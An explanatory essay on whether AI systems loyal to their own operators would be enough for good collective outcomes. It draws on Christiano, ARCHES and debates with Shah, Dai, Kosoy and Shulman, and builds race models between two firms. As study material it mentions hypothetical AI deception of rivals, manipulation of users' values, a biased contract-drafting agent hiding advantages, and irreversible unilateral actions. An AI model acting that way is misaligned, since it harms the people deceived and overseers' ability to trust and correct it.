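# Does intent-aligned AI suffice for good collective outcomes? Where the claim came from and the forms it has taken

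## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Much AI safety research aims to build systems that faithfully try to do what their operators want. But operators have rivals, and people who each get what they asked for can still end up in a situation they all dislike, as drivers in a traffic jam do. One reply is that faithful AI systems would deal with this problem themselves by seeing it early and helping their operators reach a bargain. The sufficiency claim is the strongest version of that reply. It holds that if every powerful AI system faithfully serves its own operator, good collective outcomes will follow, because the systems help their operators coordinate.

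Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are racing to build the same powerful AI system. Each can spend six months testing it for dangerous behaviour, or skip the tests and release at once. A company that releases while its rival is still testing takes most of the market. If both skip the tests, neither gains on the other, and both run a serious risk of an accident that would ruin them and many other people. Each company's managers may well skip the tests anyway, because they expect the other company to.

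Each company now gets an AI adviser that is loyal to it alone. Alder's adviser gives weight to Birch's interests only as far as Alder's managers do, and vice versa. If the sufficiency claim is right, each adviser forecasts where the race is heading and warns its company. The advisers then negotiate, each for its own side, and agree on a deal in which both companies test, each admits the other's inspectors, and a company that cheats faces a penalty large enough to make cheating pointless. Both companies sign because each prefers the deal to the race. Much of the claim's appeal is that this requires no AI that cares about humanity as a whole. Getting an AI system to serve one operator is hard, but it is a far better defined task than getting one to serve eight billion people who disagree.

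### Intent alignment, principals and delegation

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. The researcher Paul Christiano published a definition along these lines in 2018. In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast on catastrophic risk from AI, he called a system intent-aligned if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". His usual example of a system that is not intent-aligned is an AI that works towards a future full of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. The person or institution an AI system acts for is its principal, the term economists and lawyers use for anyone with an agent acting for them.

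The definition requires the system only to try to do what the person or institution wants. In a 2020 overview of AI research areas, the AI researcher Andrew Critch distinguished intent alignment from impact alignment, where the system succeeds. If Alder's adviser does its best but overlooks the flaw that ruins the company, it was still intent-aligned. The definition also doesn't restrict how the system treats anyone else, so an adviser that helps Alder deceive Birch is intent-aligned if that is what Alder wants.

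How many principals there are, and how many AI systems, makes a great difference to what can go wrong. Critch and David Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), treat the relation between people and AI systems as one of delegation and sort it into four cases, always counting the humans first:

- Single/single: one human delegates to one AI system. A traveller asks an assistant program to book a hotel.
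- Single/multi: one human delegates to several AI systems. A shopkeeper has one program that sets prices and another that reorders stock. If the first program cuts the price of umbrellas in the week when the second stops ordering them, the shop runs out, although both programs serve the same owner.
- Multi/single: several humans delegate to one AI system. A family shares a heating controller, and the grandparents want 23 degrees while the teenagers want 18.
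- Multi/multi: several humans delegate to several AI systems. Thousands of drivers use rival navigation apps, every app sends its own driver down the same quiet side street to avoid a jam, and the side street jams.

The navigation example illustrates the worry about collective outcomes (what results from the choices of all parties together, as opposed to what each party's AI achieves for it). Each app did what its driver wanted, but the collective outcome was a second traffic jam.

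The "single human" in this scheme can be an institution, if it is united and organised enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave the question of when an institution meets that condition to future research. Alder counts as one principal only while its managers, board and owners want roughly the same thing. That may get harder as the stakes rise, since founders who agreed while their system was weak can fall out over what to do with a strong one. Critch and Krueger also expect any single/single success to spread, because its makers have reason to sell copies, competitors have reason to imitate it, and outsiders will want a share of control. A world that begins with one owner and one loyal AI therefore probably won't stay that way, so the sufficiency claim has to hold in the multi/multi case.

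### How sensible choices add up to a bad result

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of people who each choose sensibly and together do badly. The police hold two suspects in separate rooms and make each the same offer. Whatever the other does, each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing than by staying silent. So both confess, and both serve longer sentences than if they had both stayed silent.

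Economists call this result Pareto-inefficient, meaning that some alternative would leave at least one person better off and no one worse off. Here the alternative is joint silence, which leaves both suspects better off. A Pareto-efficient outcome, one with no such alternative, is not necessarily good. If one suspect confesses and goes home while the silent one serves the longest sentence, that outcome is efficient, because any change would leave the suspect who went home worse off.

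An efficient deal can still be a bad collective outcome. Alder and Birch could agree on terms that suit them both but harm their customers, as members of a price-fixing cartel do. This is less likely when the deal averts a larger disaster. Critch and Krueger use human survival as their test of success partly because people can more easily agree that extinction is bad than agree on what benefits humanity. Almost any alternative to accidental extinction would leave nearly everyone better off, so there should be some deal that nearly everyone prefers. The sufficiency claim is therefore most plausible when it concerns avoiding extinction, and much less plausible when it concerns fairness.

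The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) and its companion posts use a similar standard for conflict between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with broadly human or greater ability). They count a conflict as costly if all the agents involved prefer some other outcome. This is slightly stricter than Pareto inefficiency, since every agent has to gain. The standard applies after the fact, so a fight was inefficient if a settlement would have been better for both sides, even though each may have had good reason to fight given what it knew.

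Even if the suspects met before the police separated them and each sincerely promised to keep quiet, the deal would collapse. Once separated, each could still shorten his sentence by confessing, and each would know this about the other, so neither could rely on the other's promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it. Commitment problems are one cause of bargaining failure, in which parties who could all gain from an agreement fail to reach one or to keep it. Haggling is another. Alder and Birch may both want a deal on testing, but Alder may hold out for better terms until Birch walks away.

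Both suspects know every possible sentence and neither lacks intelligence, yet a brilliant lawyer loyal to one of them will advise him to confess. A better lawyer helps only if they can also change the situation, for instance by drawing up a contract that punishes whoever talks. (Suspects who expect to deal with each other for years are in a different game, with a better chance of cooperating.) So good advice alone cannot support the sufficiency claim. The advisers, or someone else, must also give each side a reason to believe the other's promises.

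### The claim as a chain of five steps

The route from loyal AI systems to a good collective outcome has five steps, and it fails if any one of them fails.

1. Each AI is loyal. Alder's adviser is trying to do what Alder wants, and Birch's adviser is trying to do what Birch wants.
2. Each AI is competent enough to foresee the collective disaster, and it tells its principal.
3. The AIs can find an agreement that all the principals prefer to what would otherwise happen.
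4. The principals authorise the agreement, and it can be made to hold. This assumes that the people in charge will act on unwelcome advice, and that somebody can detect cheating and make it costly.
5. Nothing irreversible happens first. This assumes that warning, bargaining and signing together take less time than the disaster takes to arrive.

Step 1 requires only intent alignment. Intent alignment also covers the reporting in step 2, since a loyal adviser that foresees disaster will normally say so. Foreseeing it takes competence, and can be hard even for careful people, because the danger may lie in a combination that no party controls. Critch and Krueger give a hypothetical case. One group runs a powerful AI system that manages machine-learning work online but lacks one key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm, which the system picks up and which gives it that ability. Nobody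 can stop the resulting system, and neither group built it alone. To foresee this, an adviser to either group would have had to model the other group's plans as well as its own principal's. Critch and Krueger add that even if some people in each group had seen the danger, the incentives inside each group might have kept them working on their own product.

Step 3 assumes that a mutually acceptable agreement exists. If Alder's managers are sure of winning and care little about the accident, Birch may have nothing to offer that they would accept. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) starts from the premise that people have conflicting preferences about one another's behaviour and about the world, so AI systems aligned with different people will also have conflicting intentions. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't refute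 step 3, because a buyer and a seller have conflicting intentions about the price and still trade.

The same essay raises more serious objections to steps 4 and 5. It argues that the AI systems would act on their principals' wishes too quickly for any human process to settle the disputes, and that no AI could act as judge because not everyone affected would have accepted it in that role. Only democratic procedures, on this view, could produce a settlement that people respect. This goes too far as a general rule, since companies routinely accept private arbitrators whom nobody elected. It has more force for people outside the deal. The public bears much of the risk from Alder's and Birch's race but has no adviser in the negotiations.

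Critch and Krueger cite historical evidence on both sides. The hopeful example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which governments signed in 1987, fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. It is good evidence that rivals can authorise a binding agreement, but weaker evidence about step 5, since two companies in a race may have only months. The other example is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the trading algorithms of competing firms interacted and sent prices plunging. Prices largely recovered the same day, so nothing irreversible happened, but the firms had no time to negotiate during the crash.

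All the steps have to hold, so modest doubts about each one add up. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, there would be about a 59 per cent chance that they all held. The steps are probably not independent. A more capable adviser would presumably both foresee more and bargain better, which makes it more likely that all the steps hold, though more capable AI might also bring the disaster on sooner.

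### Three strengths of the claim

People who agree that the five steps describe how things could go may still draw conclusions of very different strength. The weak form of the claim is that aligned AI helps people coordinate, so they reach some agreements they would otherwise have missed. The middle form is that aligned AI removes most of the risk, leaving only a small part due to coordination failures. The strong form is that aligned AI is enough by itself for good collective outcomes.

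Different evidence counts against each form. One realistic case in which AI systems loyal to sensible principals still lead to disaster is enough to refute the strong form. The middle form can be true despite any number of such cases, as long as they are rare, so an argument about it has to estimate quantities, above all how much of the total danger comes from disloyal AI and how much from rivalry between people whose AI systems are loyal. These quantities are hard to estimate, and people who accept all the same examples can still disagree about them.

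Even the weak form is open to doubt, because an AI that helps its principal reach agreements also helps its principal compete. Critch and Krueger propose a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster than they can today. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase. They suggest that a rapid spread of powerful single/single AI systems could conceivably unsettle the world in the same way. The thought experiment doesn't settle whether the benefits or the harms would be greater, and it seems threatening partly because only half of humanity gets faster, but it does show that the weak form needs an argument.

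Critics have attacked the claim at each of these levels. Critch denied the strong form in 2020 when he wrote that progress on alignment, which mostly concerns the single/single case, is inadequate for ensuring existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad). He also cast doubt on the weak form by adding that alignment is "not trivially helpful" to existential safety and needs steering at the scale of society to become helpful, although he called single/single work a good first step. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* denies the middle form by claiming that solving intent alignment would not drastically reduce the risk.

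The sufficiency claim is easy to confuse with what Critch and Krueger call the optimistic view, that once people have powerful single/single AI systems, they and their institutions will manage to coordinate the use of those systems by non-technical means. On this view, diplomats, regulators and standards bodies do the coordinating, and AI advisers need not help. Evidence such as the Montreal Protocol supports the optimistic view directly, but it supports the sufficiency claim only if loyal AI systems leave people at least as able to agree as they were in 1987.

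Critch and Krueger argue that it is wise to think in technical detail about the multi/multi case before the world needs the answers, though they decline to predict whether the optimists are right. People who hold the weak form of the claim can readily agree. So can many who hold the middle form, since even a small remaining part of a very large risk may be worth years of work. People who hold the strong form have much less reason to start now, because they expect loyal AI systems to do that thinking when the time comes.

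## How the 2018 definition of alignment set coordination aside

The sufficiency claim relies on a narrow definition of "alignment" that Christiano gave in a short blog post, *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, first published on 7 April 2018 while he was working at OpenAI. He called an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", and warned that this was significantly narrower than some other definitions in use. The post discusses only one operator and one machine, and the words "coordination" and "conflict" never appear in it.

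### Motive without knowledge or ability

Christiano's model is a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. He calls such an assistant aligned even if they make serious mistakes. They may misunderstand an instruction, fail to notice that an action has a bad side effect, or notice the side effect without knowing that H would mind it. They may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Teaching the assistant more about H makes them a better assistant but not a more aligned one, since alignment concerns only their motives. The possibility of building an unaligned AI by mistake matters for the sufficiency claim because a perfectly aligned system could cause a catastrophe that way. Christiano listed this example himself, so he was not claiming that aligned systems are safe.

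Christiano also settled an ambiguity in "what H wants". If the AI buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, he still counts it as aligned, because it is trying to do what H wants and is merely wrong about what that is. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading. On the *de re* reading, the AI would have to aim for oranges, which H in fact wants. An aligned AI would also try to handle its uncertainty as H would like. To decide whether to ask about the fruit, it would weigh how much the choice matters, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be, and it could misjudge that too.

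The fruit example is harmless, but the same reading applies to the race between Alder and Birch. Alder's adviser may believe that the managers care most about winning, when they care most about the company's survival. If the adviser then helps them skip the tests, it is still aligned by this definition.

### From "control" to "alignment"

In *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”* (2016), Christiano treated the three terms as increasingly specific. Safety covered all the risks from AI, control meant getting AI systems to try to do the right thing, and value alignment meant building systems that share human preferences. By 2018 he was using "alignment" for what he had called "control". In the postscript to the 2018 post, he explained that some people had raised concerns about the phrase "the control problem", which he had taken from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He also saw a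 slight difference in meaning. Control includes ways of coping with an AI whose preferences differ from its operator's, such as locking it in a very secure box, whereas alignment means avoiding that difference in preferences.

In the discussion under the post, Christiano added that he had switched to "AI alignment" in 2017 after an email exchange with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation. One of them had suggested the term for one of Bostrom's two principal-agent problems, which are getting developers to serve the people who fund them and getting the AI to serve its developers. Christiano took it to mean the second problem, so the term excluded conflicts of interest between people when he adopted it.

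He ends the postscript by explaining that he wants a narrow term because some word has to separate this problem from others, naming "understanding what humans want" and "solving philosophy". The boundary is not entirely sharp, because he also counts clarifying the phrase "what H wants", and turning it into something that can guide an AI's behaviour, as part of the alignment problem. Alignment research therefore includes working out how a machine should interpret its operator's wishes, but not working out what people would want after long reflection.

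Christiano does not explicitly exclude coordination in the same way. He says that broader definitions include many subproblems that he considers "much less urgent" and likely to need totally different techniques, but he doesn't list them, and a commenter asked him to. The post alone doesn't show whether he would have included bargaining between rivals. The definition leaves coordination out because it has only one H. Applied to Alder and Birch, it gives two separate statements, that one adviser is trying to do what Alder wants and that the other is trying to do what Birch wants. How the advisers will treat each other depends on what the two companies want and how able the advisers are, and the definition covers neither.

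Other researchers drew the boundary in much the same place that year. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues asked how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. They proposed learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training the agent to maximise it. Their standard is more demanding than Christiano's because it covers how the agent behaves as well as what it is trying to do, so an agent that buys the wrong fruit falls short. But it too pairs one agent with one user. David Krueger, a co-author of the paper, wrote ARCHES with Critch two years later.

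In *Aligned with Whom?*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, Korinek and Balwit later named what these definitions leave out. They distinguish direct alignment, which is whether an AI system achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on larger groups, including people who never agreed to its use. In their terms, the sufficiency claim is that enough direct alignment will bring about social alignment.

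### Why motivation looked like the urgent half

The most influential reading of the definition came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, in a comment that other readers later singled out as the reason to remember the post. A common way to divide the problem of building AI that does what people want is to define the behaviour first and then find a way to produce it. Shah took Christiano to be dividing it instead into motivation (building a system that is trying to do what people want) and competence (making that system able to succeed).

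Shah and Christiano both thought motivation was the urgent part of the problem and that technical safety research should concentrate on it. Their case depends on how a well-motivated system would handle its own ignorance. Shah thought it would probably be easy to get such a system to realise that it should help people understand their values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. A system with the wrong motives has no reason to hold back in this way, and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more competent. A well-motivated system can still make mistakes, but on this view people would usually survive them and could correct them with the system's help.

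Shah later also argued that intent alignment generalises assistance games, a family of mathematical models in which an AI knows that it should serve a human's preferences but doesn't know what they are. The AI assigns a probability to each possible set of preferences and learns more by interacting with the human. Shah suggested that a machine that truly wants to help should become curious about those preferences in the same way, without anyone having to build in the model's simplifying assumptions, such as that the preferences never change. The standard form of these games also has one human and one machine.

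Shah's argument shows why one loyal system would avoid making an irreversible mistake on its own, but not that several loyal systems would avoid one that they can prevent only by acting together. A single cautious AI can put off an irreversible step while it asks its principal. Alder's adviser can recommend the same caution, but if Birch releases its system in the meantime, Alder loses the market by waiting and doesn't prevent the accident.

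### Two objections to the definition

The computer engineer Wei Dai agreed that the division could be useful but disagreed about which side of it the urgent problems fall on. He argued that classing a problem as "competence" implies that it matters less, though some of the problems classed that way were crucial, such as helping people better understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. He also disliked the term "alignment" because he felt that even using it in Christiano's sense meant accepting Christiano's priorities.

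Shah argued that a well-motivated AI would see that it should help people understand their values. Dai answered that seeing this is easy but actually helping is much harder. He also doubted that an AI could avoid irreversible, high-impact actions before it knew what people valued, because every action changes something permanently, and which changes are serious depends on what one cares about.

Dai also worried that helpful AI systems might change people's values for the worse. They might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or offer them something like a far more addictive video game. An AI that sincerely tried to help might also produce philosophical arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Each of these could happen while the AI was trying to do what its operator wanted.

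Christiano's reply dealt mainly with the terminology. He thought his definition fitted the sense in which the word was proposed to him, and he said that essentially all of MIRI's work fell within it, so he wasn't too concerned about confusion. His reply largely didn't address Dai's complaint about priorities. Of Dai's examples, manipulation by other AIs bears most directly on the sufficiency claim, because it involves more than one principal. If Birch's adviser is very persuasive and loyal to Birch, it may talk Alder's managers into a deal that is bad for Alder, or out of one that is good for both companies. Alder's adviser would try to prevent this, but its good motives don't guarantee success.

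The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy made a more basic objection in a later review of the post. She thought intent alignment was too ill-defined and, to the extent it could be defined, too weak to address the urgent core of the problem. The division into motivation and competence works best if competence is a single scale, where a well-meaning system makes harmless mistakes at the low end and few mistakes at the high end. But real systems are often far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A well-meaning system could be clever enough to carry out a sophisticated plan but too ignorant in some other respect to see that the plan was catastrophic for its user.

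In Kosoy's own, exotic example, an AI called Alpha concludes that it lives in a simulation run by another AI, Beta. The user in the simulated world would approve some irreversible action, so Alpha takes it, and the real user suffers the consequences. Shah granted that this was possible in theory but thought it would be quite surprising, especially if the developers had trained Alpha to be corrigible (roughly, to accept correction from people and help them make it). He argued that if Alpha could predict that the real user would say no, it would be hard to call Alpha intent-aligned. Kosoy replied that Alpha might be unable to predict this, and that by bringing in corrigibility Shah had conceded that intent alignment wasn't sufficient.

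Kosoy also gave an ordinary example, inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what a person wants by watching what the person does. If the technique rests on bad assumptions about human behaviour, the AI may infer a completely wrong goal and pursue it. One can describe that system as trying to do what the user wants and being mistaken, or as pursuing something unrelated. Kosoy argued that the choice between these descriptions depends on how an observer interprets the algorithm, so the distinction is a poor foundation for a safety property. Christiano had partly anticipated this objection. In his post, he called the definition "extremely imprecise", admitted that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" to an AI system, and hoped that a more precise concept would emerge as research advanced.

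Part of the disagreement was about which work to do first. Shah imagined Kosoy saying that intent alignment would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 3, while her own research programme would cut it from 10 per cent to 1. (The figures were only illustrative.) He would answer that researchers could first get the risk down to 3 per cent and then work on the rest. Kosoy responded that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if it is severe and solving it may take longer than the time available. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on how much time people will have once they can build aligned systems. If companies are already racing by then, researchers may not have time to deal with the remaining risk.

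### What Christiano said in 2018 about rivals with aligned AI

Christiano was interested in coordination even though his narrow definition of alignment left it out. In October 2018 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released an interview with him, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions to the 'AI alignment problem'*. In it he defined alignment much as he had in April and distinguished it from safety, which he described as the broader job of understanding what might go wrong with AI and what technical and political work could help. He discussed the political work at length.

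Much of it concerned coordination as a way of getting aligned AI in the first place. Developers face a trade-off between AI that is as effective as possible and AI that reliably does what people want, and competition pushes them towards effectiveness. Christiano said that in some sense this pressure was "the only reason there's a problem", though he then allowed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without it, since people are impatient for the benefits. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, cautious people could ignore the race and take things slowly. (In 2021 he said on AXRP that opting out of handing decisions to AI might be a very hard coordination problem.) He saw two ways to relieve the pressure. Developers could all agree to build the safer kind of AI, or researchers could make the safer kind equally effective.

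On this view, technical alignment work partly replaces coordination, because fewer agreements are needed if safe AI is also competitive. The sufficiency claim is instead that aligned AI makes agreements easier to reach. Both can be true, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Christiano was very uncertain whether AI developers could avoid a race to the bottom on safety, and pessimistic about any serious deal between them that relied on trust alone. Such deals are hard to verify. If two firms promise to build only AI that meets some safety standard, proving that it has kept its word may require a firm to reveal enough for its rival to copy its research. Even showing all the code on a computing cluster might not be enough, since the visible work could be a cover for the real project. Firms could accept monitors whom their rivals trust, or give up secrecy, develop AI jointly and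 compensate whoever had been ahead. He thought agreement between the United States and China would be hard if each believed it was in the lead and easy if each believed it was behind. In a blog post on honest organisations, he had suggested that firms set themselves up in advance so that outsiders could check their conduct.

He was more hopeful about the period after people have aligned AI. Asked what would happen if several firms or countries built powerful AI at once, he said that two equally strong rivals could fight, but that both would normally prefer a settlement in which each got roughly what it could expect from fighting. A party more likely to win would extract concessions from the weaker one. Humans reach such settlements most of the time, and he thought it pretty clear that AI systems would be better at it in the long run. He later developed a related idea, that aligned AI would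 let people keep their share of influence, into the strategy-stealing assumption. The settlement he describes is efficient but need not be fair, since it depends on each side's strength.

His most direct statement came in an answer about computer security. He said the core question was whether people could build AI systems that effectively represent human interests. If they couldn't, there would be so many possible forms of conflict that "we're pretty screwed in any case". If they could, computer security would be no more fundamental a problem than the possibility of war. It might still be bad, "perhaps extremely bad", but AI systems representing different people's interests would be dealing with each other, and the situation would probably be somewhat better than today's.

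This comes close to the sufficiency claim without reaching its strong form. Christiano expects a world of aligned AI to improve on the present one, in which war is a real danger, but he doesn't say that the danger would disappear. Elsewhere in the interview, he expects AI to bring enough wealth to satisfy people who mainly want happy lives. He expects the remaining conflict to come from those who care about their relative share, such as states intent on staying prominent. There is only one universe to divide, as he put it, so even excellent negotiators couldn't give all of these parties what they want.

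Christiano also warned that even with alignment solved, an AI system might be very good at designing explosives or biological weapons and not very good at helping people agree to control them. He called this problem "independent of alignment", and it applies Kosoy's point about uneven competence to whole societies. If AI systems are loyal but advance weapons research faster than diplomacy, step 1 of the sufficiency claim is met, but steps 3 to 5 may fail. Christiano also raised the possibility that AI might for a time help attackers more than defenders in computer security, though he didn't think working on this would do unusually large amounts of good compared with other causes.

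Christiano's funding choices followed the same division. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated list of research he hoped to support, he limited funding to work on existential risk from AI having irreversible unintended effects on the course of society, and excluded the risk of AI interacting with other dangerous technologies. In the 2018 interview he said that if he couldn't work on AI, he might study institutions and mechanisms for collective decisions, a subject close to his doctoral thesis, but that it seemed to offer much less leverage than AI.

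The uneven-abilities problem matters more the longer AI diplomacy lags behind the dangerous inventions it could contain. Christiano thought it plausible that AI would go from having very significant economic effects to doing literally everything in about two years. On that timetable, a one-year lag would leave people without much help from AI diplomacy for half of the transition.

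## How loyal AI advisers are supposed to produce agreement

People who expect loyal AI to lead to agreement have described two ways it could. In one, AI advisers tell their principals honestly where a rivalry is heading and help them write a deal. In the other, the AI systems invent whatever methods of bargaining and commitment are missing. Both arguments developed mostly in the comments on two posts Critch published in November 2020 and March 2021, where several readers thought he was underrating what alignment could do. How well either approach can work depends on what the principals stand to gain and lose, which is easiest to see by putting numbers on the race between Alder and Birch.

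### What advice can change in a race

The scores here measure how much a company's managers value each result. If both companies pause to test, each scores 3. If one races while the other pauses, the racer scores 4 and the other scores 0. If both race, each scores 1. Alder's managers do better by racing if Birch pauses (4 against 3) and also if Birch races (1 against 0). Birch's managers are in the same position, so both companies race and score 1, when both would have scored 3 by pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so even an adviser with perfect foresight would have to tell its own company to race.

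An enforceable treaty changes the scores. Suppose inspectors catch a racing company with probability *q*, and a company they catch loses *p* points. Racing then lowers a company's score by *qp* on average. If Birch pauses, Alder scores 3 by pausing and 4 − *qp* by racing. If Birch races, Alder scores 0 by pausing and 1 − *qp* by racing. Pausing is better in both cases when *qp* is more than 1. The penalty must therefore be above 2 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and above 10 if they catch one in ten. A penalty above 10 is more than twice what a lone racer can win, and it may be impossible to collect from a company that has just taken most of the market.

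Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse a pausing company with probability *f*, the condition becomes (*q* − *f*)*p* > 1, where *q* − *f* is how much more often they accuse cheats than honest companies. Both companies should be willing to sign as long as inspections and false accusations together lower each one's payoff by less than 2, the difference between pausing together and racing together.

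An AI adviser could help with every part of this. It could design inspections that raise *q* without revealing trade secrets, a difficulty Christiano stressed in 2018, or suggest that each company pay a deposit in advance so that the penalty is easy to collect. In this race the adviser is useful because it can make a treaty work, since its warning alone changes nothing.

Warnings matter more when a race can ruin the companies in it. The table gives Alder's score, then Birch's, for the original race and two more dangerous ones.

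| | Original race | Ruin if both race | Ruin if anyone races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only Alder races | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | −10, −10 |
| Only Birch races | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | −10, −10 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

In the middle column, Alder should race if Birch is going to pause, and pause if Birch is going to race. There are two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither company can do better by changing only its own choice. In each, one company races and the other pauses. The warning helps, because managers who didn't know about the danger would both have raced, but it doesn't settle which company pauses. Each loyal adviser has a reason to help its own company commit to racing first, and if both companies commit at once, both are ruined.

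There is also an equilibrium in which neither company can predict the other and each chooses at random. Alder is indifferent between pausing and racing when Birch races with a probability *r* that satisfies 3(1 − *r*) = 4(1 − *r*) − 10*r*, which gives *r* = 1/11. In a single confrontation, both then race with probability 1/121, a little under 1 per cent. Over fifty independent confrontations, the chance of at least one such disaster is about a third.

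In the right-hand column, racing never gains anything, so each adviser can recommend a pause without any treaty. Managers only have to believe their own adviser, but Alder's managers also depend on Birch's managers doing the same, because Alder can't save itself by pausing alone.

Real developers would face only a chance of ruin. Suppose each racing company independently has a probability *d* of causing a disaster that leaves both at −10, and that otherwise the scores are those of the original race. Racing against a company that pauses then has an expected score of 4(1 − *d*) − 10*d*, which drops below 3, the score when both pause, once *d* exceeds 1/14, or about 7 per cent. If Birch is racing, Alder may be ruined even if it pauses, but a similar calculation shows that pausing is still better for Alder once *d* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Above 9 per cent, each company should therefore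 pause whatever the other does. Between 7 and 9 per cent, each should pause if it trusts the other to do so, and a frank conversation might be enough to establish that trust.

If each company that races adds a 5 per cent risk of disaster, a loyal adviser honestly advises its company to race. Two companies that take this advice run a combined risk of nearly 10 per cent, and both would have preferred a joint pause. Choosing different scores would change the exact thresholds but wouldn't remove the problem. The problem gets worse when the disaster also harms outsiders, because a loyal adviser gives their losses only as much weight as its principal does.

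### Help with drafting, and honest warnings

Christiano made a modest version of the adviser argument in 2020. Critch had written that using aligned AI directly to make the world safer was essentially aiming to take over the world in the name of safety. Christiano said in a comment that he opposed such plans too, but that aligned systems might instead "help us negotiate or draft agreements", which didn't look to him like taking over the world. He offered this as one counterexample and did not claim that the agreements would be enough. His argument fits the original race, where the companies need a treaty and a skilled adviser helps write one that holds.

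Christiano didn't assume that alignment would automatically produce that skill. In the same discussion, he said that improving AI's relative ability at the tasks most useful for guiding society was one of the most important kinds of research other than alignment. He also thought that improving institutions directly was among the best things anyone could do, though he doubted that computer scientists were the right people to do it. Critch worried that laws and governments couldn't keep up with an economy of powerful aligned systems. Christiano replied that he hoped that if people became smarter, they would improve their legal system as they came to demand more of it.

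Another commenter suggested that once developers can build an agent that does what one person wants, they could build one that helps two people draw up an incomplete contract within limits set by a third person. An incomplete contract leaves some future situations unspecified. Alder and Birch could use such an agent to agree on testing even though neither can list every dangerous result the tests might show. The commenter thought that sloppy alignment might not be good enough for this. A drafting agent slightly biased towards Alder could hide an advantage for Alder in the clauses the contract leaves open.

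The researcher Carl Shulman made a much bolder argument in a 2021 comment on Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post about processes that lead to the same result whichever agents take part. The post includes the Production Web, a story in which automated companies trade and expand until humans can no longer survive. Shulman argued that this could hardly happen if AI systems were loyal even in a fairly minimal sense, so that a government's own AI would not blatantly lie to it about the coming extermination of humanity. Superintelligent advisers would then tell the leaders of the major powers that conflict, or unregulated havens for AI development, would probably kill them and everyone else.

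He expected leaders to act on the warning because power is concentrated. He put the output of the United States at more than $20 trillion, the combined output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion, and China's at more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. (This probably understates the concentration, because the world total appears to be adjusted for local prices, which gives poorer countries more weight, while China's figure is at market exchange rates.) He added that the AI and computing industries are even more concentrated. These governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction.

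The argument has a domestic part and an international part. Within a country, loyal advisers would help the government detect and suppress any attempt by an AI company or its products to overthrow it. A warning is almost enough here, because a government that believes the warning can use force against the company. Alder and Birch wouldn't need to trust each other if a state knew what they were doing and could stop them both.

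No authority above countries can impose a penalty on them, so the powers have to bargain. Shulman thought bargaining was feasible because only a few actors could force a slowdown, and that these actors were strong enough to accept a large "tax", in the form of slower progress, and still stay ahead of everybody else. He also thought each would be motivated to prevent its own imminent destruction, as in a nuclear stand-off, which takes much less altruism than cutting carbon emissions at the ideal pace for the whole world.

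Shulman was therefore mainly describing a race where the danger is high and falls on the people making the decision, as in the right-hand column of the table. When Critch asked how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures would avoid a race to the bottom on control of AI, he conceded that even with aligned advisers the two countries might well wreck the world by knowingly taking "gargantuan risks", though he thought they likely wouldn't. In the race above, this would be two leaders who each hear an honest risk estimate of 5 per cent and go ahead.

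He defended the middle form of the sufficiency claim, that reasonably effective one-to-one alignment would remove "a supermajority of the risk". He argued that competitive pressure does most of its harm by pushing people to hand power to AI systems that aren't properly aligned, so it would do much less harm if every available system were loyal. Critch put at least a 10 per cent chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control and safety this century until humans died out. They disagree about how much of that risk would remain with loyal AI, and neither gave a figure.

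### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Shulman's comparison has some historical support. A commenter who independently made the same comparison argued that people would be unlikely to keep deploying dangerous AI after a series of worsening accidents. Doing so would be like an alternative 1950s in which the United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons in every war where they offered a brief advantage. The commenter also saw the many nuclear near misses as a sign that strong pressure pushes states away from the worst outcome. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because only people who survive a nuclear age can look back on its near misses.

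Nuclear deterrence also shows how a very large penalty can go wrong. Critch's 2021 post describes a "flash war" in which two countries set up automatic systems to detect an attack and retaliate by annihilating the enemy. One system malfunctions and everybody dies. In a second version, humans make the final decision, but the faulty system gives them false information and everybody still dies. An enormous penalty deters cheating even when detection is poor, since *qp* is large for almost any *q*. But it also makes every false alarm more harmful, so detection has to be extremely accurate if the penalty is annihilation. Loyal AI could help by improving detection, and Critch agreed that more reliable systems would make such a war less likely, but he thought distrust and the lack of any way to de-escalate would still be essential causes.

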